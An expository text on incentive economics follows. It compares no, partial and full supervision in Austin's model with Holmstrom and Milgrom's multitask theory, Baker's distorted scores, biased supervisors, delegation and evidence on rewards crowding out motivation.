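With no supervision, the agent works about 2.29 hours on each activity, for a value of 5.22. Full supervision, with 5 hours on each, gives 25. Under partial supervision, the agent spends 45 minutes less on the unmeasured activity for every extra hour on the measured one, from the start. The best partial target is 2.67 hours, which leaves 2 hours for the unmeasured activity and gives a value of 5.33. That is about 2 percent more than with no supervision, or 1 percent on the square-root scale used for the interviewer. A target above 3.05 hours makes the customer worse off than no target, and at 5.33 hours the agent abandons the unmeasured activity.

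The contrast with the interviewer comes from how quickly tiredness builds up. In Günther and Grüning's formula, discomfort grows steeply after four hours, so an agent who must do more of one activity soon does less of the other. Stronger motivation helps, but only up to a point. At the highest motivation their model permits, where the agent values the customer's satisfaction as much as the customer does, the best partial target is 4 hours, and the agent adds 2 hours of the unmeasured activity. The value is 8, compared with 7.11 for the same agent unsupervised, a gain of 12.5 percent before the cost of measurement.

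If motivation is zero, the formula becomes *y* = 4 − *x*. The agent works four hours in total, so each extra hour on one activity means one hour less on the other. An even split is already the best use of four hours, so a target for one activity can't improve on it. This is the case where Günther and Grüning's model agrees with their account of Holmstrom and Milgrom.

Their example supports Austin's claim that partial supervision can help, but it gives a manager little reason to expect that it will. The interviewer's example is more favorable, but its numbers are just as arbitrary. Neither example shows how large the gain is in actual organizations. Both show that whether partial supervision helps depends on how much unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra hour of measured work. A manager could try to find that out before setting a target.

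### What each measure is worth

If measurement were free and exact, and did not weaken motivation, the principal would always choose full supervision in these examples. Partial supervision becomes attractive because some activities, like the search for vacancies, cost much more to measure than others.

For the interviewer whose motivation stays at 0.6, counting interviewing hours raises value from 6 to about 8.8 before any extra pay, if the principal uses the best target. The count is therefore worth up to about 2.8. Measuring search as well raises value to 10, a further gain of about 1.2. She works ten hours with or without the search measure, so this further gain comes entirely from removing the distortion. If measuring search costs more than that, the principal should do without it.

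Pay changes these figures because the agent in *Chapter Six. Bringing Internal Motivation into the Model* must be paid more as total effort rises. The interviewer also gets less satisfaction from a day when time is badly divided, so a ten-hour day requires more extra pay under partial supervision than under full supervision.

| Arrangement | Hours of interviewing and search | Value to the customer | Least extra pay | Value minus extra pay |
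|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No supervision | 3 and 3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Partial, target with the highest value | 7.35 and 2.65 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Partial, target with the highest value minus pay | 6.27 and 2.77 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Full supervision | 5 and 5 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

The principal who counts the cost of pay sets a lower interviewing target, about 6.3 hours instead of 7.35. To this principal, the interview count is worth 1.4 and the measure of search is worth 1.8. If measuring search costs 1.5, the measure is worth buying when the principal includes pay, but not when the principal judges by value alone.

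Pay also makes an overambitious target fail at a lower number of hours. With eight hours of required interviewing, the customer is still 2 units better off than with no scheme, but the extra pay is also 2, so the principal gains nothing. Between eight and nine hours, the customer still gains but the principal loses money. This would not count as dysfunction, though the principal would still be right to drop the scheme.

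Measurement costs then decide among the three arrangements:

- If the interview count costs 0.3 and the measure of search costs 1, full supervision leaves the principal 7.9, against 7.1 for partial and 6 for none.
- If measuring search costs 2.5 instead, full supervision leaves only 6.4, and partial supervision is best at 7.1.
- If the interview count also becomes expensive, at 2, partial supervision leaves 5.4 and full supervision 4.7. The principal should reward nothing and keep the 6.

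Günther and Grüning show in their version that a one-time cost of measuring affects whether to measure but not which target is best. The cost also rules out targets that bring too small an improvement to cover it. Leaving pay aside again, counting interviews helps at any target between three and nine hours if the count costs nothing. If it costs 1, the target has to lie between about 4.1 and 8.6 hours.

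In Günther and Grüning's example, nearly all the benefit comes from the step from one measure to two. They assume the principal keeps 80 percent of the customer's value as revenue. With the budget for pay fixed, measuring both activities is worthwhile up to a combined cost of about 15.8, while measuring only one is worth less than 0.09. In one of their cases, one measure is free and the other costs 5, and the principal should buy both. In another, the second measure costs 100, and the principal should use only the free one. If the free measure had cost even 0.1 in that case, the principal should have measured nothing. Their fixed budget exaggerates the benefit of full supervision, since it lets the principal demand ten hours for the price of fewer than five. Even so, the example shows that the cheapest measure may not bring most of the benefit.

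They also add random error to the measurements and assume that the principal dislikes the resulting uncertainty. The less reliable a measure is, therefore, the less the principal should be willing to pay for it, and a sufficiently noisy one isn't worth using even if it is cheap.

### Choosing among the three

A principal should choose full supervision if the improvement it brings is worth more than the cost of measuring every critical activity plus the extra pay. Kaner says full supervision is never possible, because no manager can measure and direct every detail of someone's work. If he is right, the choice is always between no supervision and partial supervision. Nehrlich reports that Austin allows that full supervision may be possible in a setting such as an assembly line, where the principal knows exactly what the worker should be doing. Austin's standard is also less demanding than Kaner's,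 since the principal has to cover only the critical dimensions. Nehrlich's own warning is that the principal has to measure all the relevant aspects equally well, or people will neglect the badly measured ones. An office that counted telephone calls to employers as a measure of search might wrongly believe it had full supervision.

Partial supervision makes sense when one critical activity is cheap to measure and another is too expensive, but only if the agent will keep up the unmeasured activity. That requires internal motivation that survives the reward for the measured activity, and a target that leaves enough time for the rest of the job. Günther and Grüning omit this qualification from their summary rule for incomplete measurement, which is that an organization should observe and reward any dimension for which it has a good, affordable measure. Their model supports the exception they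 make elsewhere in their conclusions, which is that workers who simply dislike work should face no measured rewards if any relevant dimension is too costly or unreliable to measure.

No supervision is best when even the cheapest useful measure costs more than it brings in, or when a reward would drive out too much of the agent's own concern for the customer. In the interviewer example, it becomes the better choice when a reward would cut her motivation from 0.6 to below about a third, and a somewhat smaller fall is enough once the principal has to cover extra pay. The principal then accepts a shorter day's work because the interviewer still divides it well. If she has no motivation to begin with, leaving her alone produces nothing, and a principal who cannot afford full supervision has no good way to get the job done with measured rewards.

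## When flat pay beats incomplete incentives, and whether full coverage is enough

Five years before Austin's book, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a flat wage can beat a reward for measured results. They wanted to explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, even though the single-task model implies that pay should rise with output.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a dispute over how to pay American teachers. Some reformers wanted to tie pay to students' test scores and expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a flat salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills that standardized tests cover. In the model, either side can be right, depending on how the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's effort.

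### The best commission when one task goes unmeasured

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The test result equals the effort on basic skills plus random noise with variance *v*. The teacher dislikes risk to the degree *r*, does some of both kinds of teaching without any reward, and receives a salary plus a commission *b* on the test result. The school wants the commission that maximizes the value of the teaching, minus the teacher's cost of effort and the compensation for risk. That commission is

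*b* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rv*(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more on higher-order thinking. *C*₁₁ is how quickly teaching basic skills gets more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and *C*₂₂ is the same for higher-order thinking. *C*₁₂ is positive if more of one makes the other more burdensome, as when both use up the same hours.

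The numerator is the net value of drawing effort into basic skills. For each extra unit of effort there, the teacher withdraws *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units from higher-order thinking, each worth *B*₂. The commission therefore shrinks when the tasks compete more or when the unmeasured task is more valuable.

In the denominator, *rv* again reflects the compensation a cautious agent needs for exposure to luck. The term in brackets is the difficulty of getting more effort on basic skills when the teacher can cut back on the other task. Competition between the tasks lowers this difficulty, which slightly offsets the fall in the numerator.

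The following table takes *B*₁, *C*₁₁, *C*₂₂ and *rv* all equal to 1.

| Relation between the tasks | *C*₁₂ | Value of the unmeasured task, *B*₂ | Best commission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| They help each other | −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| They compete strongly | 0.9 | 1 | 0.08 |
| They compete, and the unmeasured task is worth twice as much | 0.5 | 2 | 0.00 |
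| They compete, and the unmeasured task is worth three times as much | 0.5 | 3 | −0.29 |

With independent tasks, the answer is one half, as in the single-task model. In the last row, the school would do best to charge the teacher for good test results, because each unit of effort on basic skills displaces higher-order thinking that is worth more. A real school could hardly do this, because a teacher who can lower test results without effort would simply let them fall, without teaching any more higher-order thinking. The best feasible commission is therefore zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

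The noise term has less empirical support than the rest of the formula. The model predicts weaker incentive pay in more uncertain lines of work, but Canice Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds little consistent evidence of that pattern. The argument about competing tasks doesn't depend on noise, though. With *v* at zero, the commission for independent tasks would be 1, and competition of 0.5 would still cut it in half.

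### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about flat pay concerns a more extreme case. A homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, courtesy or helpful advice. They prove that the best contract consisting of a fixed sum and a commission then has no commission at all, under three conditions:

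- The contractor's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour of care is exactly as burdensome as an hour of speed.
- The unmeasured activity is critical, so the job is worth nothing without it.
- The contractor will do some work for a fixed sum, up to the point where more work becomes unpleasant, and will divide that work as the homeowner asks.

With any commission for speed, however small, the contractor earns more by moving an hour from care to speed and loses nothing. The contractor therefore spends no time on care, and the job becomes worthless. If the homeowner instead penalizes speed, the contractor spends no time on it, which is also worse than dividing the hours as the homeowner asked. A fixed sum avoids both problems. The argument doesn't depend on luck, so it also holds for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

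A single unobservable task rules out all measured rewards in this special case, but Günther and Grüning treat that as a general rule. The table above gives a counterexample, in which the school should pay a commission of 0.29 even though the tasks compete and the test doesn't measure one of them. When the teacher finds a long day of one kind of teaching more burdensome than a mixed day, a small reward moves only some of the teacher's effort.

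The rule also fails if the job keeps enough of its value without the unmeasured activity. Suppose a mechanic will gladly work four hours a day, and a longer day of *T* hours has a cost of (*T* − 4)²/2. If each hour of tool care adds 100 percent of the base value of the repairs, as in the earlier formula *x*(1 + *y*), the best split of four hours under a flat wage is worth 6.25. A commission of 1 per hour of repairs gets five hours of repairs and no tool care, which is worth 5, or 4.5 after subtracting the cost of the longer day. The flat wage is better, even though tool care isn't critical. But if each hour of tool care adds only 30 percent, the flat wage yields about 4.0 and the commission still yields 4.5. The garage should then pay for repairs and accept neglected tools.

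Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the harder it is to measure the activities competing for an agent's attention, the weaker the reward for any one of them should be. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodeling seldom reward timely completion, though delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buildings are more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check their quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation: homeowners often change the design halfway through, so a deadline would no longer hold.

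### Tasks that help each other, and jobs that can be split

Sometimes working on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. A teacher who drills fractions may learn where students get stuck and then need less preparation to teach problem solving. In this case *C*₁₂ is negative, and the best commission in the table rises to 0.86. With a perfectly accurate test, it would be 1.5. That is more than the effort on basic skills alone is worth, because the commission also increases the teaching that nobody measures.

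This is different from two tasks being more valuable together, as interviewing and searching for vacancies are, since those still compete for the interviewer's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula directly includes only the links between tasks in the agent's cost. The customer's need for both tasks enters only through *B*₁ and *B*₂. That need makes things worse when a reward leaves too little effort for the unmeasured task, because *B*₂ then rises.

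A principal who can't measure everything may be able to divide the job instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two equally able workers and a large number of small tasks, some easier to measure than others. They find that each task should belong to just one worker. One should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards and less total work, and the other should get the easily measured tasks, with stronger rewards. In an employment office, one person could be rewarded for interviewing while another looked for vacancies on a flat wage. The interviewer could no longer neglect the search for vacancies, because it wouldn't be part of the job.

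Dividing the job doesn't help when the measured and unmeasured parts belong to the same act. An employer can't make one employee responsible for the number of interviews and another for their quality, so an employee measured on the number can still rush them. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can group tasks.

Ownership can work in a similar way. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the remainder. The managers of company-owned restaurants did nearly the same job but typically had no explicit incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees can safely be given a strong reward for current sales because they also own the restaurant's future value and would lose by running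 it down. A salaried manager with the same reward could neglect the building and the customers' goodwill, which accountants measure badly.

A principal can also limit the activities that compete for an agent's time. An office may ban personal telephone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 percent of working hours. In the model, such bans are most useful where performance is hard to reward, so Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement. A salesperson on commission needs fewer rules because time spent on private business already costs the salesperson money.

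### What Austin changes

Austin adds internal motivation, a separate customer, and pay for reaching a target. Internal motivation fits into Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations more easily than the contrast between the two models suggests. Their cost function covers everything the agent likes or dislikes about the work, and they assume that people may enjoy working up to a point. They also note that a flat wage achieves the best possible result when the agent shares the principal's objective.

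If we subtract the motivated interviewer's satisfaction from her tiredness in the earlier ten-hour example, *C*₁₂ is exactly zero at the three hours she spends on each task when unsupervised. At that point, the extra tiredness from more interviewing and her concern for the waiting applicants cancel out, so the formula recommends a positive reward for interviewing even though both tasks use the same hours. Without her concern for the customer, the tasks would compete one for one and a flat wage would be best.

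The separate customer makes less difference. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal receives the value of the work directly, and Austin's principal receives revenue that depends on the customer's satisfaction, so both want much the same mix of activities. The customer matters mainly because the agent can care about them.

A commission keeps rewarding the measured task however much of it the agent has done, while a target stops rewarding it once the agent reaches the target. An agent who enjoys working up to four hours, and doesn't care how they are divided between tasks, will abandon the unmeasured task for even the smallest commission on the measured one. With a target of two hours on the measured task, the same agent can reach it and still spend two hours on the unmeasured task, as the principal asks. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of incentive models, presents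 it as a weakness of targets that effort stops once the agent passes the hurdle. This is a weakness when the job has only one task, but it can be an advantage when there is other work to do.

Targets don't remove the danger, since they can be set too high, and an agent whose results depend on luck may overshoot them to be safe. But they weaken the case for flat pay because the principal can limit how much of the measured activity to reward.

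Austin strengthens the case for flat pay in another respect. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent's cost function is the same under every pay scheme, so a flat wage can be better only because it avoids distortion or risk. In Austin's model, a flat wage may also protect the agent's internal motivation, which gives the principal a reason to hesitate to tie pay to measures even when the measures are good.

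In practice, the two theories support similar warnings. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said one of the main lessons of 25 years' work was that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". He thought it was typically best to avoid them, and sometimes to use no pay for performance at all. His example was the bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

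### A score that responds to everything

The economist George Baker showed, in papers from 1992 and 2002, that a measure can respond to every activity and still misdirect effort. In Austin's model, by contrast, full supervision prevents distortion, which suggests that dysfunction arises only when the principal fails to measure some critical dimension. Gibbons gives a simple version of Baker's result.

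For example, suppose a support engineer answers customers' calls and fixes the faults that cause them. A unit of effort on calls is worth 1 to the company, and a unit on fixing faults is worth 2, because it prevents later calls. The company's performance score covers both activities, but it gives 2 points for a unit of effort on calls and 1 point for a unit on fixing faults. The cost to the engineer of each activity is half the square of the effort spent on it, so effort on one doesn't raise the cost of effort on the other. The engineer doesn't mind risk and earns *b* per point.

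The engineer keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more matches the reward for it, so effort on calls is 2*b* and effort on faults is *b*. The value of this work is 2*b* + 2*b* = 4*b*, and its cost is 2.5*b*². Value minus cost is greatest when *b* = 0.8.

| Arrangement | Effort on calls and on faults | Value | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 per point | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
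| 0.8 per point | 1.6 and 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 per point | 3.2 and 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Pay for value itself | 1 and 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At every rate of pay, the engineer does twice as much work on calls as on faults, although the best mix would be twice as much on faults as on calls. Changing *b* changes only how hard the engineer works.

We can draw the two sets of weights as arrows from the same point. The value arrow goes 1 across and 2 up, and the score arrow goes 2 across and 1 up. The angle between them is about 37 degrees, and its cosine is 0.8. In general, the best reward per point is the length of the value arrow divided by the length of the score arrow, multiplied by this cosine. The lengths only adjust for the size of the units, so doubling every score would halve the reward per point. The best achievable gain is the square of the cosine times what the company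 could get by paying for value directly, here 0.64 × 2.5 = 1.6. This gain shrinks as the angle widens, from the full 2.5 at zero degrees to nothing at 90.

Correlation is a poor guide to this angle. Gibbons gives the example of a firm's accounting earnings and its share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be closely correlated, yet a manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings has a reason to neglect investments that would pay off later. A more precise measure can even lead to worse decisions. Holmström advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay. Removing it would make their pay less dependent on luck, but they would make worse investment decisions if the oil price didn't affect their pay.

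Holmstrom and Milgrom describe earlier work by Baker in which the agent has only one task. On some days the measure responds strongly to effort that isn't worth much, and the agent, who can tell which days these are, works hard at the wrong times. It's hard to attribute this to the principal forgetting a dimension of the job.

The support engineer's score causes distortion but not dysfunction in the strict sense. An engineer with no internal motivation would do nothing without a reward, and the two activities don't compete, so customers gain from every increase in pay even after the company starts to lose by it. Dysfunction can occur only when the worker would provide some value without the incentive. Suppose an interviewer will work six hours for a flat wage and divide them evenly between interviewing and search, for a value of 6 on the scale used earlier. She finds all hours equally tiring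 and has no motivation of her own. If her office gives 2 points for an hour of interviewing and 1 for an hour of search, she will interview all day, and the value of her work will fall to zero even though the office measures and rewards both critical activities.

The motivated interviewer from the ten-hour example would respond less drastically. If each point earned her about 0.26 units of pay, the value of her day would rise from 6 to about 9.8, more than any target for interviewing alone could achieve. The value would fall below 6 only if she earned more than 1.6 units per point. A badly weighted score can therefore be very useful when the reward per point is low but harmful when it is high.

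### Unequal precision

Even with a separate, unbiased measure for each activity, a principal can set the wrong weights. Suppose search and interviewing are equally valuable per hour in the best mix, the count of interviews contains no error, and the error in the measure of search has a variance of 3. Let *r* be 1. A principal who applied the single-task formula to each measure separately would pay a commission of 1/(1 + 0) = 1 for interviewing and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 for search. An interviewer who finds all hours equally tiring would again stop searching.

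The principal has to pay her the same rate for both activities to get her to do both. If an extra hour's work gets harder at the same pace as in the single-task model, the best common rate is 0.25. The error in measuring search therefore cuts the reward for interviewing by three quarters, even though interviews are counted perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to consider all of an agent's incentives together also applies to jobs where every task is measured.

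### Buying more measures, or asking a supervisor

Adding a measure can correct the weights. If the company could measure the engineer's effort on faults separately, it could pay 0.5 for each point of the old score and 1.5 for each unit on the new measure. The total reward would then equal the value of the effort, which is 1 for a unit on calls and 2 for a unit on faults. This would raise the net gain from 1.6 to 2.5, so the company should pay up to 0.9 for the new measure.

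In theory this works whenever there are at least as many distinct measures as tasks, even if all of them favor the same task. Suppose the only other score available gives 3 points for calls and 1 for faults. The company could pay 5 per point on the first score and charge 3 per point on the second, and the totals would again be 1 for calls and 2 for faults. But this would also multiply any random errors in the two scores by 5 and 3, and a cautious engineer would need a lot of extra pay to accept that risk.

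In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, Thiele (2007) asks who should gather extra measures when they cost money. The principal can pay for them directly or hire a supervisor, who may be better at observing the work but must also be motivated to do it carefully. Thiele finds that hiring a supervisor is generally better when the free measure is poorly aligned with value and the supervisor's evaluations are precise enough. If the free measure is already fairly well aligned, the gain is too small to cover the cost of motivating a second person, and the principal should usually invest directly.

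Measuring a neglected task more closely may still take effort away from another. Thiele cites the University of Rochester's business school, which changed its evaluation and reward system in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly, but research output declined.

A supervisor may also care more about some tasks than others. Delfgaauw and Souverijn (2014), in *Biased Supervision*, imagine a salesman in a retail chain's store. Headquarters sees only his sales. The store manager sees more of his work, but she is active in the local community and cares more about good service than the chain does. If his bonus depends on her opinion, he will put too much effort into service and too little into selling. In their model, her bias distorts his effort exactly as a badly weighted performance measure does, and headquarters should make the bonus smaller as her bias grows.

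Two biased sources can correct each other if they favor different tasks. Headquarters can pay a bonus only if the salesman both reaches a sales target and gets a good evaluation, so the target stops the manager from demanding too much service and her evaluation stops him from neglecting it. In many cases this produces the best mix of sales and service. The agency in Blau's study that combined statistics with supervisors' judgment, and limited the weight of the statistics, may have benefited in the same way. Delfgaauw and Souverijn cite a retail bank that gave some local managers individual sales figures for staff whose bonuses they had previously set by judgment alone. Sales activity and profit both rose.

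The combination fails if the manager notices too little of the salesman's work, because he can then ignore her and meet the target with the least effort. It also fails if he can easily falsify the sales figures, because the target then no longer restrains the manager. And if she favors the same task as the sales figures, but more strongly, headquarters cannot correct the bias by subtracting her opinion, as it could with a second score, because even if a good evaluation lowered the salesman's pay, she could still control him by threatening to give him one.

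### Falsified records and Austin's reply

The falsified interview slips in Blau's office are a different problem, because the managers did measure what was going wrong. Broad measures can be gamed too. Gibbons recounts that division managers at the H.J. Heinz Company received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the company. Sears paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

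Holmström had run into the problem in his first job, as a 23-year-old planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. The company had built a planning model of all its factories, with thousands of variables. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get them the investment they hoped for, and he came to doubt the data, a problem that more variables would not have solved.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for manipulation, such as doctored accounting figures, but they say little about it. They note in a footnote that if manipulation wastes resources, the principal should weaken rewards to limit it, and that the resulting pay can be the same as when the measure is noisy. The two cases differ more for the customer, because inventing referrals takes up working time and noise in a count of interviews doesn't.

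Austin's reply to all these cases is that dysfunction accompanies measurement unless the organization can eliminate "the latitude to subvert measures", which he equates with making the measures perfect. He calls perfect measurement a special case, and the only alternative he offers in that passage is to prevent certain uses of the information, for instance through a culture in which evaluating people by the numbers is unthinkable. On this view, a score that gives too much credit for calls and a record that staff can alter are both imperfect measures, so an organization that relies on either has only partial supervision, even if its managers believe it is full.

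This reply is partly fair. Under full supervision in Austin's model, the principal knows how much effort went into each activity and can demand a particular combination. The company can't work out that effort from the support engineer's score. Two units of effort on calls and one on faults earn 5 points, and so do one unit on calls and three on faults, though the first combination is worth 4 and the second 7. The score responds to both activities but doesn't really measure either. Baker's result therefore refutes the practical belief that a scheme is safe once every important activity affects the score, but it doesn't refute Austin's model.

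The reply, however, makes the claim that dysfunction arises only from omitted dimensions less informative. The claim is informative if managers can list the critical dimensions and check that each has a measure, but on that reading it is false, as the badly weighted score, the unequal commissions and the falsified records show. If instead any room for subversion means that something was missing, almost no case could count against the claim. At Sears one could say that the scheme omitted honesty, and at Heinz that it omitted the following year. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they are much easier to supply after the scandal than before it.

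Even the revised claim needs another condition. Suppose an employment office can observe both activities perfectly, nobody can falsify anything, and the managers order nine and a half hours of interviewing and half an hour of search. The interviewer does exactly as they ask, without subverting anything, yet the value of her day is 4.4, against 6 if they had left her alone. Austin excludes this case by assuming that the principal knows what the customer wants, but the Soviet planners didn't know. His model does support the claim that rewards don't harm the customer when the measures leave no room for subversion and the principal demands the best mix of activities, with at least as much total work as the agent would have done unsupervised.

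## Delegation as the alternative, and why partial measurement is taken for full

A principal who cannot afford to measure every critical activity can set targets for some of them, or pay a flat wage and accept less work. Austin adds a third option, in which the principal tries to strengthen the agent's own wish to please the customer and then lets the agent decide how to divide the work. He calls this delegatory management, or *delegation*.

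### What delegation costs and when it pays

In Austin's model, an unsupervised agent already divides effort in the best mix but stops too early. Delegation strengthens the agent's internal motivation, so the agent works longer and keeps the same mix. Austin advises the principal to compare the total profit from the best possible investment in measurement with the total profit from the best possible investment in delegation.

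With no supervision, the interviewer with the ten-hour limit works ten hours times her motivation, so a motivation of 0.6 gives a six-hour day. If her manager can raise her motivation to 0.8, she will spend four hours on each activity, and the value of her day will rise from 6 to 8. Her payoff also rises, from 1.8 to 3.2, so she needs no extra pay. The table compares this with the best measured scheme, net of extra pay, at the measurement costs used earlier.

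| Cost of measuring interviews and search | Best choice without delegation | What it leaves the principal | Delegation is better if it costs less than |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.3 and 1 | Full supervision | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 and 2.5 | Partial supervision | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 2.5 | No supervision | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Delegation has to be almost free to compete with complete measurement when that measurement is cheap, but the principal can spend a good deal on delegation and still gain when complete measurement is expensive.

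It is harder to say what makes up the cost of delegation. In Nehrlich's review, Austin's manager leads by example, persuades, and gives clear direction, all of which takes time. Austin also discusses lifetime employment, which is expensive for a firm when there is little work. The Code Arcana reviewer found this part of the book unsatisfying because Austin names cultures that he thinks motivate people well, such as Japanese manufacturing, but offers no compelling way to get employees to produce more. In terms of the example, he explains what a rise in motivation from 0.6 to 0.8 would be worth but says much less about how to bring it about.

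Sometimes measurement and delegation both cost too much. In *Chapter Twelve. When Neither Management Method Seems Recommended*, Austin imagines that the US Department of Defense hires a firm to build a missile guidance system. The work is complex, and nobody has done it often enough to know what to measure. Delegation is expensive too, because the workers belong to another organization and the principal is a government bureaucracy. His second example is large software development.

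A principal in this position can try to change the job, for instance by standardizing the work to make it easier to measure. Austin thinks managers do this too readily and calls the habit the standardization reflex.

### Whether the agent knows and cares

Delegation works only if agents know what the customer wants and want to provide it. Nehrlich calls this the weakest part of the book because Austin offers very little data to support either assumption.

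In *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations*, an extract from the book, Austin argues that employees learn things on the job that their employer does not know. An interviewer who telephones employers every day will probably know better than her manager which of them are about to hire. Nehrlich's counterexample is a recent graduate whose manager has twenty years' experience. The graduate may eventually learn a great deal, but delegation would be a poor choice in the first month.

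Agents may also know the job without knowing what customers want. Code Arcana quotes a passage in which Austin says that customers, when asked, mention only one of three kinds of wishes. They leave out needs they assume every product will meet and features they would like but have not thought of. Agents who rely on asking customers may therefore get the mix wrong.

Suppose the interviewer wrongly believes that customers want three hours of interviewing for every hour of search. She then spends six hours of an eight-hour day interviewing and two searching, and the day is worth about 6.9 instead of 8. This loses more than half of what the manager gained by motivating her. Product managers could prevent this loss by passing on what they know about customers, as Code Arcana suggests.

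Nehrlich writes that in his experience not all employees want to do the right thing. He accuses Austin of making convenient assumptions, just like the managers Austin criticizes. Austin and Larkey reply, in effect, that people choose knowledge work because they like it, so motivating them is less of a problem than directing their effort.

Their own example shows how serious the problem of direction can be. The head of a struggling software company told them about one of her most talented developers, who opposed software patents. While the company worked to meet a client's deadline that might decide its survival, he was also writing a program to generate random patent applications, apparently to frustrate the patent authorities. He finished the client's work on time. Some of his effort still went to a cause the customer had not asked him to serve, though he was plainly not lazy and nobody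 had distorted his effort with a reward.

Austin's agent has only one kind of internal motivation, the wish to produce what the customer values, so the model doesn't cover this developer. Philip Selznick, a sociologist who studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, described a similar problem in 1949, in which units given authority over their own work tend to become committed to goals of their own. Nehrlich's objection limits Austin's advice but doesn't undermine the logic of the model. Before relying on delegation, a manager has to find out whether the staff know and care about the customer, and the model doesn't show how to do that.

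### Whether rewards weaken internal motivation

If measured rewards didn't affect internal motivation, a principal could combine them with delegation. Psychologists and economists call the loss of internal motivation caused by an outside reward *crowding out*. In the interviewer's case, a target for interviewing was no longer worthwhile if it cut her motivation from 0.6 to below one third.

In a classic experiment in 1971, Edward Deci paid college students to solve puzzles they found interesting, then later left them alone with the puzzles and some magazines and timed how long they kept solving puzzles for no pay. In another, two years later, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterward, and gave the rest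 nothing. One to two weeks later, the children could draw or do something else during free play. Those who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9 percent of their time drawing, compared with 17 percent for those who got nothing and 18 percent for those who got a surprise.

The children in the surprise group received the same certificate and lost no interest, so the harm seems to have come from drawing in order to get the reward. Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey explain the psychological theory in a chapter of *Business performance measurement*, edited by Neely (2002), which also contains Austin and Larkey's chapter. A reward can strengthen people's motivation if they take it as a sign that they are good at something, or weaken it if it makes them feel controlled. Even a bunch of flowers from a manager can have either effect, depending on whether the employee sees it as appreciation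 or as a way of getting more work out of them.

Researchers have argued for decades about how general the effect is. Reviews of 20 studies in 1992 and 50 studies in 1995 both supported crowding out. In 1996 Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron reviewed the same kind of evidence and concluded that the effect was largely a myth. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with a larger review, in which they separated interesting tasks from dull ones and tangible rewards from praise. (Osterloh and Frey put the number of experiments in it at 68, but the published paper gives 128.)

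For interesting tasks, the 1999 review reported how much less people chose to do the task once the reward had stopped:

| What people were rewarded for | Effect on later voluntary work, in standard deviations |
|---|---:|
| Taking part | −0.40 |
| Completing the task | −0.36 |
| Performing well | −0.28 |
| Praise, with no tangible reward | +0.33 |

These effects are modest. With a difference of −0.28, the average person in the rewarded group would rank at about the 39th percentile of the unrewarded group.

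The reward most like performance pay did the least damage. This fits poorly with Osterloh and Frey's rule for managers that a closer link between reward and performance crowds out more motivation. They add, however, that the rule holds only when people experience the reward as more controlling than informative. In 2001, Cameron and two colleagues went further, finding no loss of interest and sometimes a gain when rewards depended on how well people did. They accepted that promised, tangible rewards reduce later interest in an enjoyable task when the link to performance is loose. The two sides now agree that paying people merely for doing something they enjoy can backfire, but they still disagree about paying for good performance.

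These experiments also measure what people do after a reward has ended, which is slightly different from what Austin's model depends on. In the model, the reward for interviewing continues, and the danger is that the interviewer stops caring about search while it does. A person could lose interest in unpaid drawing without neglecting the other parts of a paid job.

Studies outside the laboratory are closer to real decisions, but they don't address Austin's question much more directly. In one Swiss community, 50.8 percent of the people surveyed said they would accept a nuclear waste facility. When the researchers added an offer of money, acceptance fell to 24.8 percent. This result concerns civic duty rather than effort at work.

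A study of 116 managers in Dutch companies found that those whose superiors controlled them more closely worked fewer hours. Closer control may have crowded out their internal motivation, or superiors may keep a closer watch on managers who work less. Osterloh and Frey themselves accept that performance pay raises output in simple jobs, where there is little internal motivation to lose.

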